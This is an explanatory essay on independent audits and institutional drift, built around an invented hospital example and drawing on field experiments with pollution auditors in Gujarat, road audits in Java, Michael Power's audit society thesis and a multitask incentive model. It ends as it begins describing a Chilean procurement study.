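# Independent audits as a check on institutions, and why they often certify the wrong things

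## What is an independent audit, and how does an institution drift?

In an independent audit, someone outside an institution or system examines it against stated criteria and reports a judgement. National audit offices examine how ministries spend public money, accounting firms examine company books, and certification bodies examine factories and laboratories. People who depend on an audited institution usually cannot inspect it themselves. A depositor has no access to the bank's ledgers, and a patient under anaesthetic cannot watch the surgeon scrub, so both have to rely on someone who can check for them.

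One reason to want an independent auditor is drift, the gradual movement of an institution's or system's conduct, standards or purpose away from what its founders or the public intended. Suppose a hospital's staff must complete a hygiene record for every operation, listing the time of cleaning, the cleaner's name and the antibiotic the patient received. Each spring an outside auditor reads 200 of the year's 5,000 records and finds them complete, so the hospital keeps its certificate. Over three years, wound infections rise from 2 in every 100 operations to 4. Nobody has forged anything, but the form has no box for how well the cleaner did the job.

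For auditing, it is enough to define an institution as any lasting organisation that outsiders depend on. Scholars of public administration often use the word more narrowly. *Guardians of Public Value* (Boin, Fahy and 't Hart, 2021), following the sociologist Philip Selznick, reserves it for organisations that people value beyond the technical job they do. The book remarks that people scrutinise a well-loved institution less than other organisations and forgive its lapses for longer. This applies to the broader sense too, so an organisation with a good name can drift a long way before anyone challenges it.

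### The three parties

Every audit involves the people who rely on the institution, the auditee (the institution, company or system being examined) and the auditor. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), a common frame of reference for national audit offices, uses the terms intended users, responsible party and auditor. In the example, the intended users are patients and the health ministry that pays for their operations.

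The relying party is easy to forget because it is often absent. *The five elements*, a short guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), requires at least one intended reader other than the party responsible for the matter being examined. A report that managers commission and only they will read is therefore advice rather than an audit. The reader can still belong to the same organisation. ICAEW treats a hospital board that wants a check on its own managers as a separate party, for example, but patients learn nothing from the check unless the board publishes the result.

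ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. If a hospital hires an outside consultant but controls the work, the check is still "first-party", the same as a check by the hospital's own staff. An insurer that buys operations from the hospital and sends its own people to inspect it makes a second-party check, because it has a user's interest in the result. A third-party check requires someone with neither tie. The vocabulary also distinguishes independence from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome, so an auditor over whom the hospital has no power may still lack impartiality if they hope it passes.

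### The five parts

Scope comes first. It is what the auditor has permission and instructions to examine. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018) define it as the "extent and boundaries" of the audit, which generally means the places, units, activities and period the audit covers. (ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) replaced that edition in May and mainly expands the guidance on remote auditing.) At the hospital, the scope is the surgical hygiene records for one calendar year and does not include the patients' wounds.

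The criterion is the standard against which the auditor judges what they find. Here, the criterion is that at least 98 in 100 records have every box filled in. IAASB's *A Framework for Audit Quality* (2021), from the board that issues international auditing standards, appears alongside a list of qualities to look for in a criterion: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. The hospital's criterion is highly reliable, because two auditors with the same forms will reach the same count, and anyone can understand it. But it does badly on relevance and completeness, because it leaves out infections, which a patient choosing where to have an operation would want to know about.

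Most criteria rest on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one assessor might measure by counting complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, and another by counting repeat purchases within three months. A firm could easily do well on one measure and poorly on the other. The hospital's proxy has two steps, since complete forms stand in for clean theatres, which stand in for wounds that heal. It shows the tendency to favour what can be checked, which the accounting scholar Michael Power has written about at length.

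Auditors have limited time and money, so they generally work from samples, as ISO acknowledges, and confidence in their conclusions depends on how they chose those samples. IAASB ranks direct observation above asking people questions. By that ranking, an hour spent watching the cleaners is stronger evidence than an interview with their supervisor. IAASB also allows auditors to accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them or the audit is meant to check whether they are genuine. The hospital's auditor therefore does nothing improper by taking the forms at face value.

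An auditor's judgement can be stronger or weaker. INTOSAI distinguish reasonable assurance, where the auditor states that the auditee does or does not comply in all material respects, from limited assurance, where the auditor reports only that nothing came to notice to suggest non-compliance. They add that no audit can give absolute assurance. A favourable judgement may lead to a certificate, which is a public statement that the auditee met the criteria within the scope. The hospital's certificate is accurate, but a visitor who concludes from it that the wards are safe has assumed a scope and a criterion that it never had. The certificate may also be out of date, because a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period under audit and, as IAASB note, does not establish whether the process will go on working.

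Formal accounts of auditing are more likely to omit consequences than any other part. The IAASB handbook lists five elements of an audit (a three-party relationship, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report), but consequences are not among them. Writers on algorithm audits tend to go further. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, a study of audits of forensic DNA software, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) adopt a definition by Birhane and colleagues that makes accountability the aim of an audit. They add that the audited organisation must face consequences or otherwise be responsible for acting on the outcome. Certification has some consequences built in, since ISO/IEC rules allow the issuing body to suspend or withdraw a certificate. If the invented hospital failed its audit, the ministry would hold back part of its budget until the records were in order.

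In ordinary use, "audit" overlaps with several other words. In an audit, the auditor gathers evidence about an auditee and judges how far it meets criteria set beforehand. An inspection is an examination of a particular thing, such as one operating theatre on one morning, against detailed requirements or, where the requirements are general, by professional judgement. Certification is an independent body's statement that an auditee has met the requirements. Accreditation is a similar statement that the certifying body itself is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. Evaluation is the broadest term and covers any assessment of how well something performs, whoever makes it and whether or not it has consequences.

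### Three kinds of drift

In performance drift, results get worse while the standard stays the same. Suppose the hospital's own rule allows 2 infections per 100 operations, but the rate on its wards rises to 4. Anyone who knows the rule and counts the infections will find the gap.

In standard drift, the institution closes the gap by loosening its standard to match its performance. The hospital's infection committee notes that patients are older than they used to be and raises the limit to 3, then to 4 a year later. Or it keeps the limit but stops counting infections that a family doctor treats after the patient has gone home. Each change comes with a reason and may look sensible at the time. By the end, the hospital is back within its limit with twice as many infected patients as before, and its reports no longer show the earlier fall in performance.

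Purpose drift is stranger because the institution may be getting better at something other than its original purpose. Suppose the ministry starts paying per operation, and the managers come to run the hospital for volume. They shorten the cleaning between patients and accept infections as a consequence of doing more operations. Nobody hides the infection rate of 4 in 100, but the managers no longer focus on it in meetings. Boin and colleagues describe a milder route, mission creep, in which an organisation takes on new ambitions and tasks that distract from its original aims. Even a falling infection rate would not prove that the hospital still served its purpose. It could return to 2 in 100 by turning away frail patients, who may be the people the town built it for.

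Many changes are not drift. Boin and colleagues describe institutions that change in order to remain the same, altering whatever they must to protect their core. Moving the hygiene records from paper to computer is one such change. Even the higher infection limit might be right, if the patients are so much sicker that no hospital could keep to the old one. That is a question of fact, but a committee whose hospital benefits from one answer is badly placed to settle it.

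### Anchors and outside judges

An external anchor is an outside judgement that the institution cannot revise and that has consequences for it. The hospital's infection committee is not an anchor, because the hospital appoints it and can overrule it. If a university team published the true infection rate every year, the hospital could not change the figure, but the figure would not be an anchor if the ministry ignored it and patients never heard of it. The yearly record audit is an anchor, because the managers cannot rewrite its findings and a bad one would cost them money. However, it checks the hospital's paperwork rather than its infection rate.

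Auditors are best suited to catching performance drift, provided that the criterion covers the performance that is drifting. Because they compare conduct with an existing standard, they will pass a hospital at 4 if the limit is now 4. Some auditors do have room to question the standard. INTOSAI distinguishes compliance audits, which test conduct against rules, from performance audits, which ask whether a programme is economical, efficient and effective, and in a performance audit the auditor normally selects the criteria. The IAASB also expects auditors to decide whether criteria are suitable before using them. An audit office free to choose its criteria might well have asked about infections, though it would still have needed an accepted idea of what the hospital was for.

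Scientific reviewers, researchers who examine the data and methods behind a claim, are suited to checking claims of fact, and standard drift often depends on such claims. The committee said that older patients made the higher limit unavoidable, and a reviewer with the admissions data could check whether age accounts for the rise. But the reviewer has no special authority on how many infections the town should accept in return for shorter waiting lists.

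That last question is about purpose, and it suits a citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Its members can say whether the hospital should exist to perform as many operations as possible or to treat the people other hospitals turn away, though they are no better than other visitors at judging whether an operating theatre is clean. Their answer becomes an external anchor only if the hospital or the ministry has to act on it, or at least face some consequence for refusing.

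### Audit placement

Audit placement is the choice of which variable to check, at which point in a process, and when. In the hospital, the process runs from buying disinfectant through cleaning, filling in the form and operating to the state of the wound a month later. The current audit checks the form, in spring, with notice. An auditor could instead swab the theatre surfaces on an unannounced morning, or telephone a sample of patients thirty days after surgery. Swabbing can give warning before anyone is hurt, though bacteria on a table are still a proxy. Telephoning patients gets much closer to what they care about, but comes too late for those already infected. Gradual change is also hard to see from one visit to the next, since a rise from 2 to 4 over three years is slight in any one year.

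Audits of artificial intelligence (AI) use the same vocabulary with a few additions. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings that a computer adjusts using examples, called training data, rather than from rules that a programmer writes. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. A benchmark score is a proxy for the ability or safety property people want to know about. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether among the public or inside the company that built it. The scope of an AI audit may be limited to the model or, as Jin and colleagues point out, include the wider system of software and people around it.

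## When does an audit change what an institution does?

Outside auditors change conduct in some settings and make almost no difference in others. Economists have studied why with field experiments, in which researchers choose by lottery which factories or villages face a new kind of check. Later differences between those chosen and the rest then come from the check rather than from the kind of place that got it. The most detailed of these experiments took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, spent two years changing who picked, paid and checked the auditors of polluting factories there.

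### The conflict of interest when the auditee pays

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Under the scheme, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a firm to audit them every year. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured what came out of the chimney and the waste pipe, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

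An auditor hired by the plant it inspects has two reasons to be lenient. A plant that dislikes its report can hire another auditor next year, so a reputation for leniency brings in business. And if both sides know in advance that the report will show compliance, the auditor can save money by not measuring anything. Prices in Gujarat suggest that many auditors were doing this. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800 at the time) in travel and laboratory work. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and in interviews both auditors and plants said that a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000.

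The scheme's rules were strict. Audit teams needed qualified members and recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to audit. But officials at the Board believed the reports were wrong and treated them as a formality. Plant owners had even sued to end the scheme, arguing that the Board never followed up.

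Duflo and colleagues measured how wrong the reports were using back-checks, which are second measurements by someone independent of the auditor. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced and took the same readings at the same spots. For particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in chimney smoke, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants were under the limit and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the back-checks, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

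The auditors' readings crowded just below the limit, but the engineers' readings did not. Crowding with an innocent cause would have appeared in both sets of readings, whether plants aimed for that level because further cleanup costs money or the regulator set the limit where most plants already were. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which fits with auditors writing down a safe number without taking a sample. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

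The auditee also picks and pays the auditor in financial accounting, food-safety certification and many other fields, and the same question arises about the funding of AI evaluators. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

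Reputation gives auditors some incentive to be honest, as defenders of the arrangement can point out, because a clean report is worth more when the auditor is known to be honest. The same economists found some evidence that auditors with a name for accuracy charged higher prices even in Gujarat, but this was plainly not enough to keep the reports honest.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A control group of 240 stayed under the old rules. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other 233, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small margin. Engineers back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit visit. Auditors knew the odds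 of a back-check but not which readings the engineers would repeat.

In the second year the researchers added pay for accuracy. For each pollutant they subtracted the engineers' back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant. They averaged these gaps separately for six water pollutants and three air pollutants, then averaged the two results to get the auditor's score. An auditor whose readings matched the engineers' exactly scored zero, and one whose readings were one standard deviation too high scored 1. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

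Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report false compliance, a fall of 23 percentage points. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. Their staff, training and equipment were presumably the same under both, so the difference probably came from the changed incentives rather than from the scheme attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with 39% of the auditors' particulate readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

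The plants responded as well. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than in the control group. Biochemical oxygen demand, which indicates how much organic waste is in water, averaged 191 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment elsewhere, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations on that measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the limit itself but would still leave the average plant at about five times the limit.

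A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the estimated fall in pollution. Capping the most extreme values shrinks the estimate to 0.14 or 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and were also far above average on other pollutants. Water pollution fell, but any change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be chance.

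Pollution fell while compliance barely moved, probably because of how the Board punished plants. When its own inspectors found a plant polluting at less than one and a half times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from a truthful report, and they made almost all of the cuts in pollution. A plant slightly over the limit could expect little more than a letter. This explanation is an inference, because the penalty figures show how the Board treated its own inspection results, and nobody randomly varied the penalties.

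Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test them separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep choosing lenient ones. Assigning auditors at random would not help much if the fee was too low to cover the measurements. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or hand part of it back to the plant.

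Two patterns suggest that auditors respond both to being checked and to being paid for accuracy, two separate parts of the new rules. The pollution that auditors reported had been falling at plants under the new rules, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors also reported more accurately at control plants after engineers had recently back-checked one of their clients. But these are comparisons over time or between auditors, so the lottery does not rule out other explanations.

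Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call the figures far from definitive. They also warn that two years is a short trial and that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. According to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study, the regulator was convinced enough to change its rules in January 2015 so that auditors would be assigned to plants at random and have their work double-checked.

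### Audits that officials expect

In the Gujarat experiment, every eligible plant was already supposed to be audited, and the reform changed how honest the audits were. An earlier experiment in Indonesia changed how likely an audit was. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface dirt roads with government money, typically about $8,800 per village. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. After the money was awarded but before building began, villages in randomly chosen subdistricts learned that their projects were certain to be audited.

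Olken needed his own measure of theft because the village accounts always balanced. After construction, engineers dug ten small holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken treated the difference between the road's estimated cost and what the village claimed to have spent as missing money. Some material is lost even in honest construction, so he also built four short test roads to estimate how much loss to allow for.

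In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of spending was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. Most of Olken's calculations show a fall of about eight or nine percentage points, but one that covers only the roads, without the culverts and walls beside them, shows a fall of about five points, which could be due to chance. An audit cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by an estimated $468.

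The auditors visited some villages both during and after construction, and others only after the engineers had finished measuring. Theft fell about equally in both groups. The threat of an audit therefore seems to be what reduced theft, since the auditors had no chance to correct anything in the second group before the engineers measured.

Almost a fifth of the money went missing even when an audit was certain, and the audit results suggest why. Auditors found fault in 90% of villages, but mostly with the paperwork. In half of the villages the daily expense ledger broke the rules, and in 38% officials had not followed the procedure for inviting bids. Villages with better paperwork did tend to have less money missing, but a missing receipt does not prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare.

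Officials had more reason to fear their neighbours. The auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting, and exposure could cost a village head the next election. The audits had their largest effect where the head faced re-election within two years. In those villages, Olken's estimates suggest that an audit would bring missing spending down to about 6%. Election dates were not part of the lottery, however, so villages with an approaching election may have differed in other ways. (Audited projects also gave more jobs to officials' relatives, which the auditors did not check.)

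Research on Brazil points to a still larger role for voters and courts. The Brazilian government chose municipalities for audit by public lottery and published the findings. Ferraz and Finan (2008) found that mayors did worse at the next election when an audit had exposed corruption. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found less corruption in municipalities that had already been audited, and attributed this mostly to mayors' fear of legal action. In both studies the audit worked because someone other than the auditor could punish a mayor for what it revealed.

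Olken also tested whether villagers could do the checking themselves. In some villages his team sent 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending fell by no more than about three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Missing wages fell, probably because workers came to defend their own pay, but missing materials, which made up most of the cost, did not, since nobody in particular loses when a road is short of gravel. Anonymous comment forms reduced theft only where schools handed them out; where neighbourhood heads did so, the comments were more favourable.

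A check may also achieve less when another is already in place. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) built on Olken's experiment in a later paper with the same main title, *Monitoring Corruption*, and separated the villages by whether an audit was due. Invitations and comment forms cut missing spending substantially where no audit was due, but made no difference where one was. The researchers argue that people put less effort into watching officials when they expect a credible auditor to do it for them.

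### Why more inspection may achieve little

More frequent inspections, which the Indonesian results might suggest, raised compliance only slightly in Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that the same economists ran alongside their Gujarat audit study. They doubled the rate of inspection for a random group of plants and required that the extra visits be assigned by lot.

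In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants assigned extra inspections were more than twice as likely as those in the control group to be visited, and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. Even with more visits, the Board was no more likely to discover extreme polluters, the plants it punished severely, which emitted about five times the limit or more. Records of visits and citations alone would therefore have made the policy look more successful than it was. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), in the working paper of the same title, estimated that the average inspection cost plants assigned extra inspections about half as much as it cost plants in the control group.

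When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they went where they expected trouble. Half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while those the Board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The random visits were assigned without this knowledge and went mostly to ordinary plants. Using a mathematical model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues calculated that inspections targeted by the Board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The Board's information was still poor, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

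Random selection helped in one Gujarat experiment and hindered in the other because it was used to decide different things. The audit experiment assigned auditors to plants at random, which broke the commercial tie between them. The inspection experiment chose at random which plants would get an extra visit, so the Board could not use what it already knew about where to look. A regulator can assign auditors at random and still send its own inspectors to the worst plants.

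A trial in Surat, one of the two cities in the audit experiment, bears on whether better measurement would make inspectors less important. The trial, described in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2023), covered 317 plants, all of which had to install devices that continuously measured the particulates in their chimneys. Before the trial, nearly a third of the plants were over the legal limit. A lottery assigned 162 of the 317 plants to a new market in which a plant had to hold a permit for every kilogram it emitted. The rest stayed under the old rules with their devices running.

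The same kind of reading had different consequences in the two groups. In the control group it could not serve as evidence in court, because national rules required a measurement in person, and the Board did not use it to decide where to inspect. In the market it determined how many permits a plant owed. When two plants held too few permits at the end of the first trading period, the Board charged them twice the maximum permit price for every unit of excess emissions. After that, nearly every plant held enough permits. Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30% less than plants in the control group, depending on how one fills in the readings missing because devices failed to report.

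Plants in the trial with the same kind of monitoring behaved differently under different rules. The trial had no group without devices, so it cannot show what continuous measurement achieves alone. Nor can enforcement explain the whole gap between the groups, because plants in the market could also trade permits, and their limit applied to their total emissions instead of the concentration in the smoke. The Board also lowered the overall cap over the first several trading periods, so part of the fall in emissions reflects a tougher standard.

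### The conditions under which audits bind

An audit seems most likely to change conduct when the auditee cannot choose or dismiss the auditor, when someone checks the auditor's work, and when a bad finding has consequences the auditee wants to avoid. Publicity can be such a consequence when officials do not act. No experiment described here varied any one of these conditions alone, so the case for each relies on inference as well as experimental results.

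The case for not letting institutions choose their own auditors comes mainly from an experiment in Gujarat, where a package of reforms that included this change made reports more truthful and reduced pollution. The claim that the package needed this change is an inference from the economics of the old market, though a fairly safe one. Weaker measures had already failed. The old rules made plants change auditors after three years and threatened dishonest auditors with expulsion, but 29% of readings still falsely showed compliance.

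The health ministry could do the same for the hospital in the earlier example by drawing the auditor's name by lot and paying the fee from a charge on all hospitals. In more complicated institutions, a new auditor every year might do harm. Duflo and colleagues note that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so assignments of several years may work better.

Similar evidence supports checking the auditor. The Gujarat package included back-checks, and reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the back-checks mattered. They also made the threat of expulsion somewhat more credible. That threat had existed only in the written rules, since a regulator can hardly expel auditors for false readings if it never takes its own. But the Indonesian auditors reduced theft without any comparable system of back-checks and bonuses. They worked for the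 state and had no business to win from the villages, so they may have had less reason to lie. Olken warns that this might not last, because auditors who return to the same villages every year have more chances to arrange bribes, and he suggests rotating them.

Back-checks also require something a second person can measure again. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later with the same equipment, or dig another hole in a road. An auditor's judgement that a hospital's managers take safety seriously is much harder to check, and two auditors who disagree about it may both be honest. The experiments therefore provide evidence mainly about audits of physical quantities. The idea that back-checks would keep auditors honest when the criterion calls for judgement is an extrapolation.

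Several results suggest that an audit changes what an institution does only if someone acts on the findings. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants faced the harshest penalties and made the largest cuts, while extra inspections mostly missed the plants with the most to lose. In Surat, plants emitted less where they had to pay for their measured emissions. A direct test would keep the audits the same and vary the penalties at random, and none of these studies did that. The Surat trial comes closest, but it also changed the type of rule and its strictness.

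The Gujarat results suggest that publicity is not always necessary. Auditors sent their reports to the plant and the Board, which could act without public pressure because it had the power to cut off a plant's electricity. In Java, where prosecution was unlikely, most of the pressure seems to have come from the open meeting and the next election. But the auditors read out their findings in every audited village, so Olken could not compare public audits with secret ones. It is reasonable to infer that publicity can replace an official penalty if the people who hear the findings can act on them, such as by voting.

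The firmest experimental result about timing is that an audit can change behaviour before it happens. Village officials building roads in Java stole less because they knew that auditors were coming. They learned this before they had bought materials or hired workers, when they could still decide how much to steal. An audit announced after the road was finished could only have changed how they accounted for the money.

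## Why do audits settle on what is easy to check?

A hospital that expects an audit might clean its operating theatres more carefully, or it might just make sure that staff have filled in every form. If the auditor reads only the forms, completing them takes less work than cleaning better and is just as likely to earn the certificate.

The accounting scholar Michael Power has argued since the early 1990s that audits push institutions towards paperwork even when everyone involved is honest. He made the case most famously in a 1994 essay and a book, *The Audit Society* (1997). Economists have since tested parts of the idea, mostly without using his terms, by looking at what officials do after an audit.

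### Power's argument

Power's essay starts from the usual reason for audits, which is that people who supply money often cannot watch those who spend it. In 1980s Britain, governments gave public bodies more say over their own affairs but still wanted central control, and audit seemed to offer both. Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, gives a hostile but close reading of the rest of the argument.

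An auditor who visits for a few days has to reach a judgement that other people may challenge. A count of signed forms is much easier to defend than an impression that the cleaners were conscientious. Auditors therefore ask for records, and institutions that want to pass create them. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, describes organisations that set up control systems and reporting structures largely so that an outsider has something to inspect.

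The audit can then move a step further from the work. Reading thousands of records is slow, so the auditor examines the system that produces them, an approach Power calls a systems audit. Suppose the hospital tells a senior nurse to review the hygiene forms every month and report to a committee. Next spring the auditor reads the committee's minutes to confirm that the reviews took place, without checking the forms or the patients' wounds.

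Eventually the records also shape how managers think about the institution's performance, and managers discuss the completion rate because they have a figure for it. Power links this to an old warning by the sociologist Philip Selznick that organisations go wrong when they attend to methods at the expense of goals. He also borrows Bromley and Powell's term "means-end decoupling" for procedures that people follow faithfully without anyone knowing how far this serves the purpose. This differs from fraud or window-dressing, because the hospital's staff do complete the forms and the nurse does review them.

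Power argues that such audits survive repeated failures because the public usually believes an audit establishes more than it does, and because this belief is useful. Auditors can charge for a high level of assurance, and regulators can point to the audit as proof that they are supervising. If newspapers reported the infections at the hospital, the ministry could demand another audit, and the new auditor would again need evidence.

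### The critics and Power's later view

Maltby objects that Power never defines auditing. He treats the idea of audit as more important than what particular auditors do, which lets him count company accounts, medical audits and environmental audits as examples of one thing. She also thinks he neglects history. In nineteenth-century Oldham, cotton companies with many small shareholders chose amateur auditors from among them, so the auditors had their own savings at stake. Local newspapers published the audited accounts. This evidence suggests that auditing can serve the people who rely on it and need not become a ritual.

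Some of the rules that auditors check exist for good reasons. Maltby points out that British standards for electrical goods help to distinguish safe appliances from ones that electrocute people. Even an audit that a company pays for can reveal serious problems. In 1997 the accounting firm Ernst & Young reported dangers to workers' lives at a factory making Nike shoes in Vietnam.

Her complaint about evidence is more serious. She cites a 2004 study of public management in eight countries by Christopher Hood and colleagues, which found that the role of audit had not grown dramatically and had if anything declined. Hood and colleagues called Power's thesis a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable, or choosing cases because they show the effect one is trying to explain. Someone who collects stories of harmful audits will find plenty but cannot tell from them how common such audits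 are.

Maltby ends by suggesting that the complaints about auditing come from doctors, academics and senior civil servants who would rather not answer to patients, students and taxpayers. This may well be true of some of them, but a surgeon who resents the hygiene form can still be right that it doesn't show how well anyone cleaned the theatre. The eight-country study doesn't rule this out either, since it covers how much auditing there is and not what the auditors look at. Her criticisms weaken Power's claim that auditing has taken over society more than his explanation of why auditors end up reading records.

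*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) returns to three of these criticisms: that Power wrote mainly about Britain, that he chose his cases badly, and that he had no theory of how auditing habits sustain themselves. He responds to them, especially the last, in his 2019 article on the audit trail, the chain of documents linking a reported figure to the events behind it. Staff first make simple, standardised records, such as ticks on a checklist or answers to a questionnaire. Other people then combine these into totals, ratings and rankings.

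According to Power, people who make and use such records every day come to treat the totals as facts about performance, even though they know how crude the records are. University staff may think a ranking is absurd and still feel proud when their department rises in it. Once people have this habit, they extend it to new subjects. This would explain why organisations often keep more records than any rule requires, and why complaints from the staff who fill them in do so little to stop the records from multiplying.

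The article also describes a benefit of auditing. Aims such as fairness or sustainability are vague, and busy managers can easily forget them. A record gives managers something definite to act on. Power cites the accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood, who observed that the cost of patient care was an idea of health economists that hospitals could not use without accounting. If the hospital telephoned every patient thirty days after surgery and entered the answers in its system, the managers would consider infections again because of their attachment to figures. Power describes a trade-off between the risks and benefits of recording what people value. This is a theory, and he does not measure how often the benefits outweigh the risks.

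Easily collected digital records may change the trade-off. Power (2022), in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, suggests that accounting, security and surveillance are becoming hard to tell apart. A sensor could record how long a cleaner spends in each theatre without the cleaner writing anything down. That record would be harder to falsify than the form, but time spent in the room is still a proxy for whether the table is clean.

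### When the measured task crowds out the other one

The economist Charles Goodhart noted in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Before the hygiene form counted towards the certificate, a complete form may have been a fair sign of a clean theatre, because careful staff did both jobs well. Once the budget depends on the forms, careless staff complete them too, so the forms no longer distinguish careful staff from careless ones. The psychologist Donald Campbell went further in the same decade, arguing that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more reason others have to corrupt it, and the more its use distorts the activity it was meant to track.

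Goodhart's law implies that the hospital's forms stop being informative. Campbell's law implies that the cleaning itself may also get worse, but neither Goodhart nor Campbell specified when that happens. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) worked out the conditions in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using a model of an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

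Take a cleaner who, with no reward attached to either task, spends one hour of a shift on forms and five hours cleaning. Let *x* be the extra hours the cleaner spends on forms and *y* the extra hours of cleaning, with a negative number meaning a cut. In a simplified version of the model, the personal cost of departing from the usual routine is

½*x*² + ½*y*² + *kxy*

where *k* measures how far the two tasks draw on the same time and energy. The hospital pays a reward *p* for each extra hour on forms. It pays nothing for extra cleaning, because the auditor never sees it. The cleaner adjusts each task until one more hour would cost as much as it earns, so *x* + *ky* = *p* and *y* + *kx* = 0. Solving the two equations gives

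*x* = *p* / (1 − *k*²) and *y* = −*kp* / (1 − *k*²).

If *k* is 0, time spent on one task does not make the other more burdensome. With *p* at 1, the cleaner spends a second hour on forms and still cleans for five hours. If *k* is 0.5, cleaning falls to four hours and twenty minutes, and if *k* is 0.9, it falls to about a quarter of an hour. If *k* is 1, the burden depends only on the total hours worked. An hour on forms is then as burdensome as an hour of cleaning but earns more, so the cleaner stops cleaning.

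The damage here comes from the time the form takes away from cleaning. Even a fairly good form may do a lot of harm if it takes an hour out of every shift, whereas a useless one filled in while the floor dries does little harm beyond the false comfort it gives. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest, since the cleaner in the example began by cleaning for five hours without any reward for it.

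Some tasks help each other, which in the model means that *k* is below zero. If the form lists every surface in the order the cleaner should wipe it, filling it in may remind the cleaner what to do, and a reward for complete forms would then improve the cleaning as well. Power came to allow for the same possibility with audit trails. The hospital could find out whether it holds for a particular form by swabbing the tables.

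Holmström and Milgrom's full model also allows for measurement error and for employees who dislike risk. They concluded that an employer who can measure only one of two competing tasks should often weaken the reward for it, sometimes to the point of paying a flat wage. They also suggested putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another. The hospital could hire a clerk to complete the forms, which would leave the cleaners more time to clean. The certificate would be no more informative, though, because the auditor would be checking how diligently the clerk completed the forms.

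The best remedy, where possible, is to measure the outcome directly. The Gujarat auditors measured pollution in smoke and waste water, so when they reported honestly, a plant had little to gain from better paperwork. In much of government, no outcome can be measured as directly, so auditors check whether officials followed the procedure.

### How audits discouraged auctions in Chile

An official whose procedures are audited can sometimes avoid checks by choosing a different procedure. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found that officials who buy goods and services for public bodies in Chile did this after visits from the Comptroller, the national audit agency.

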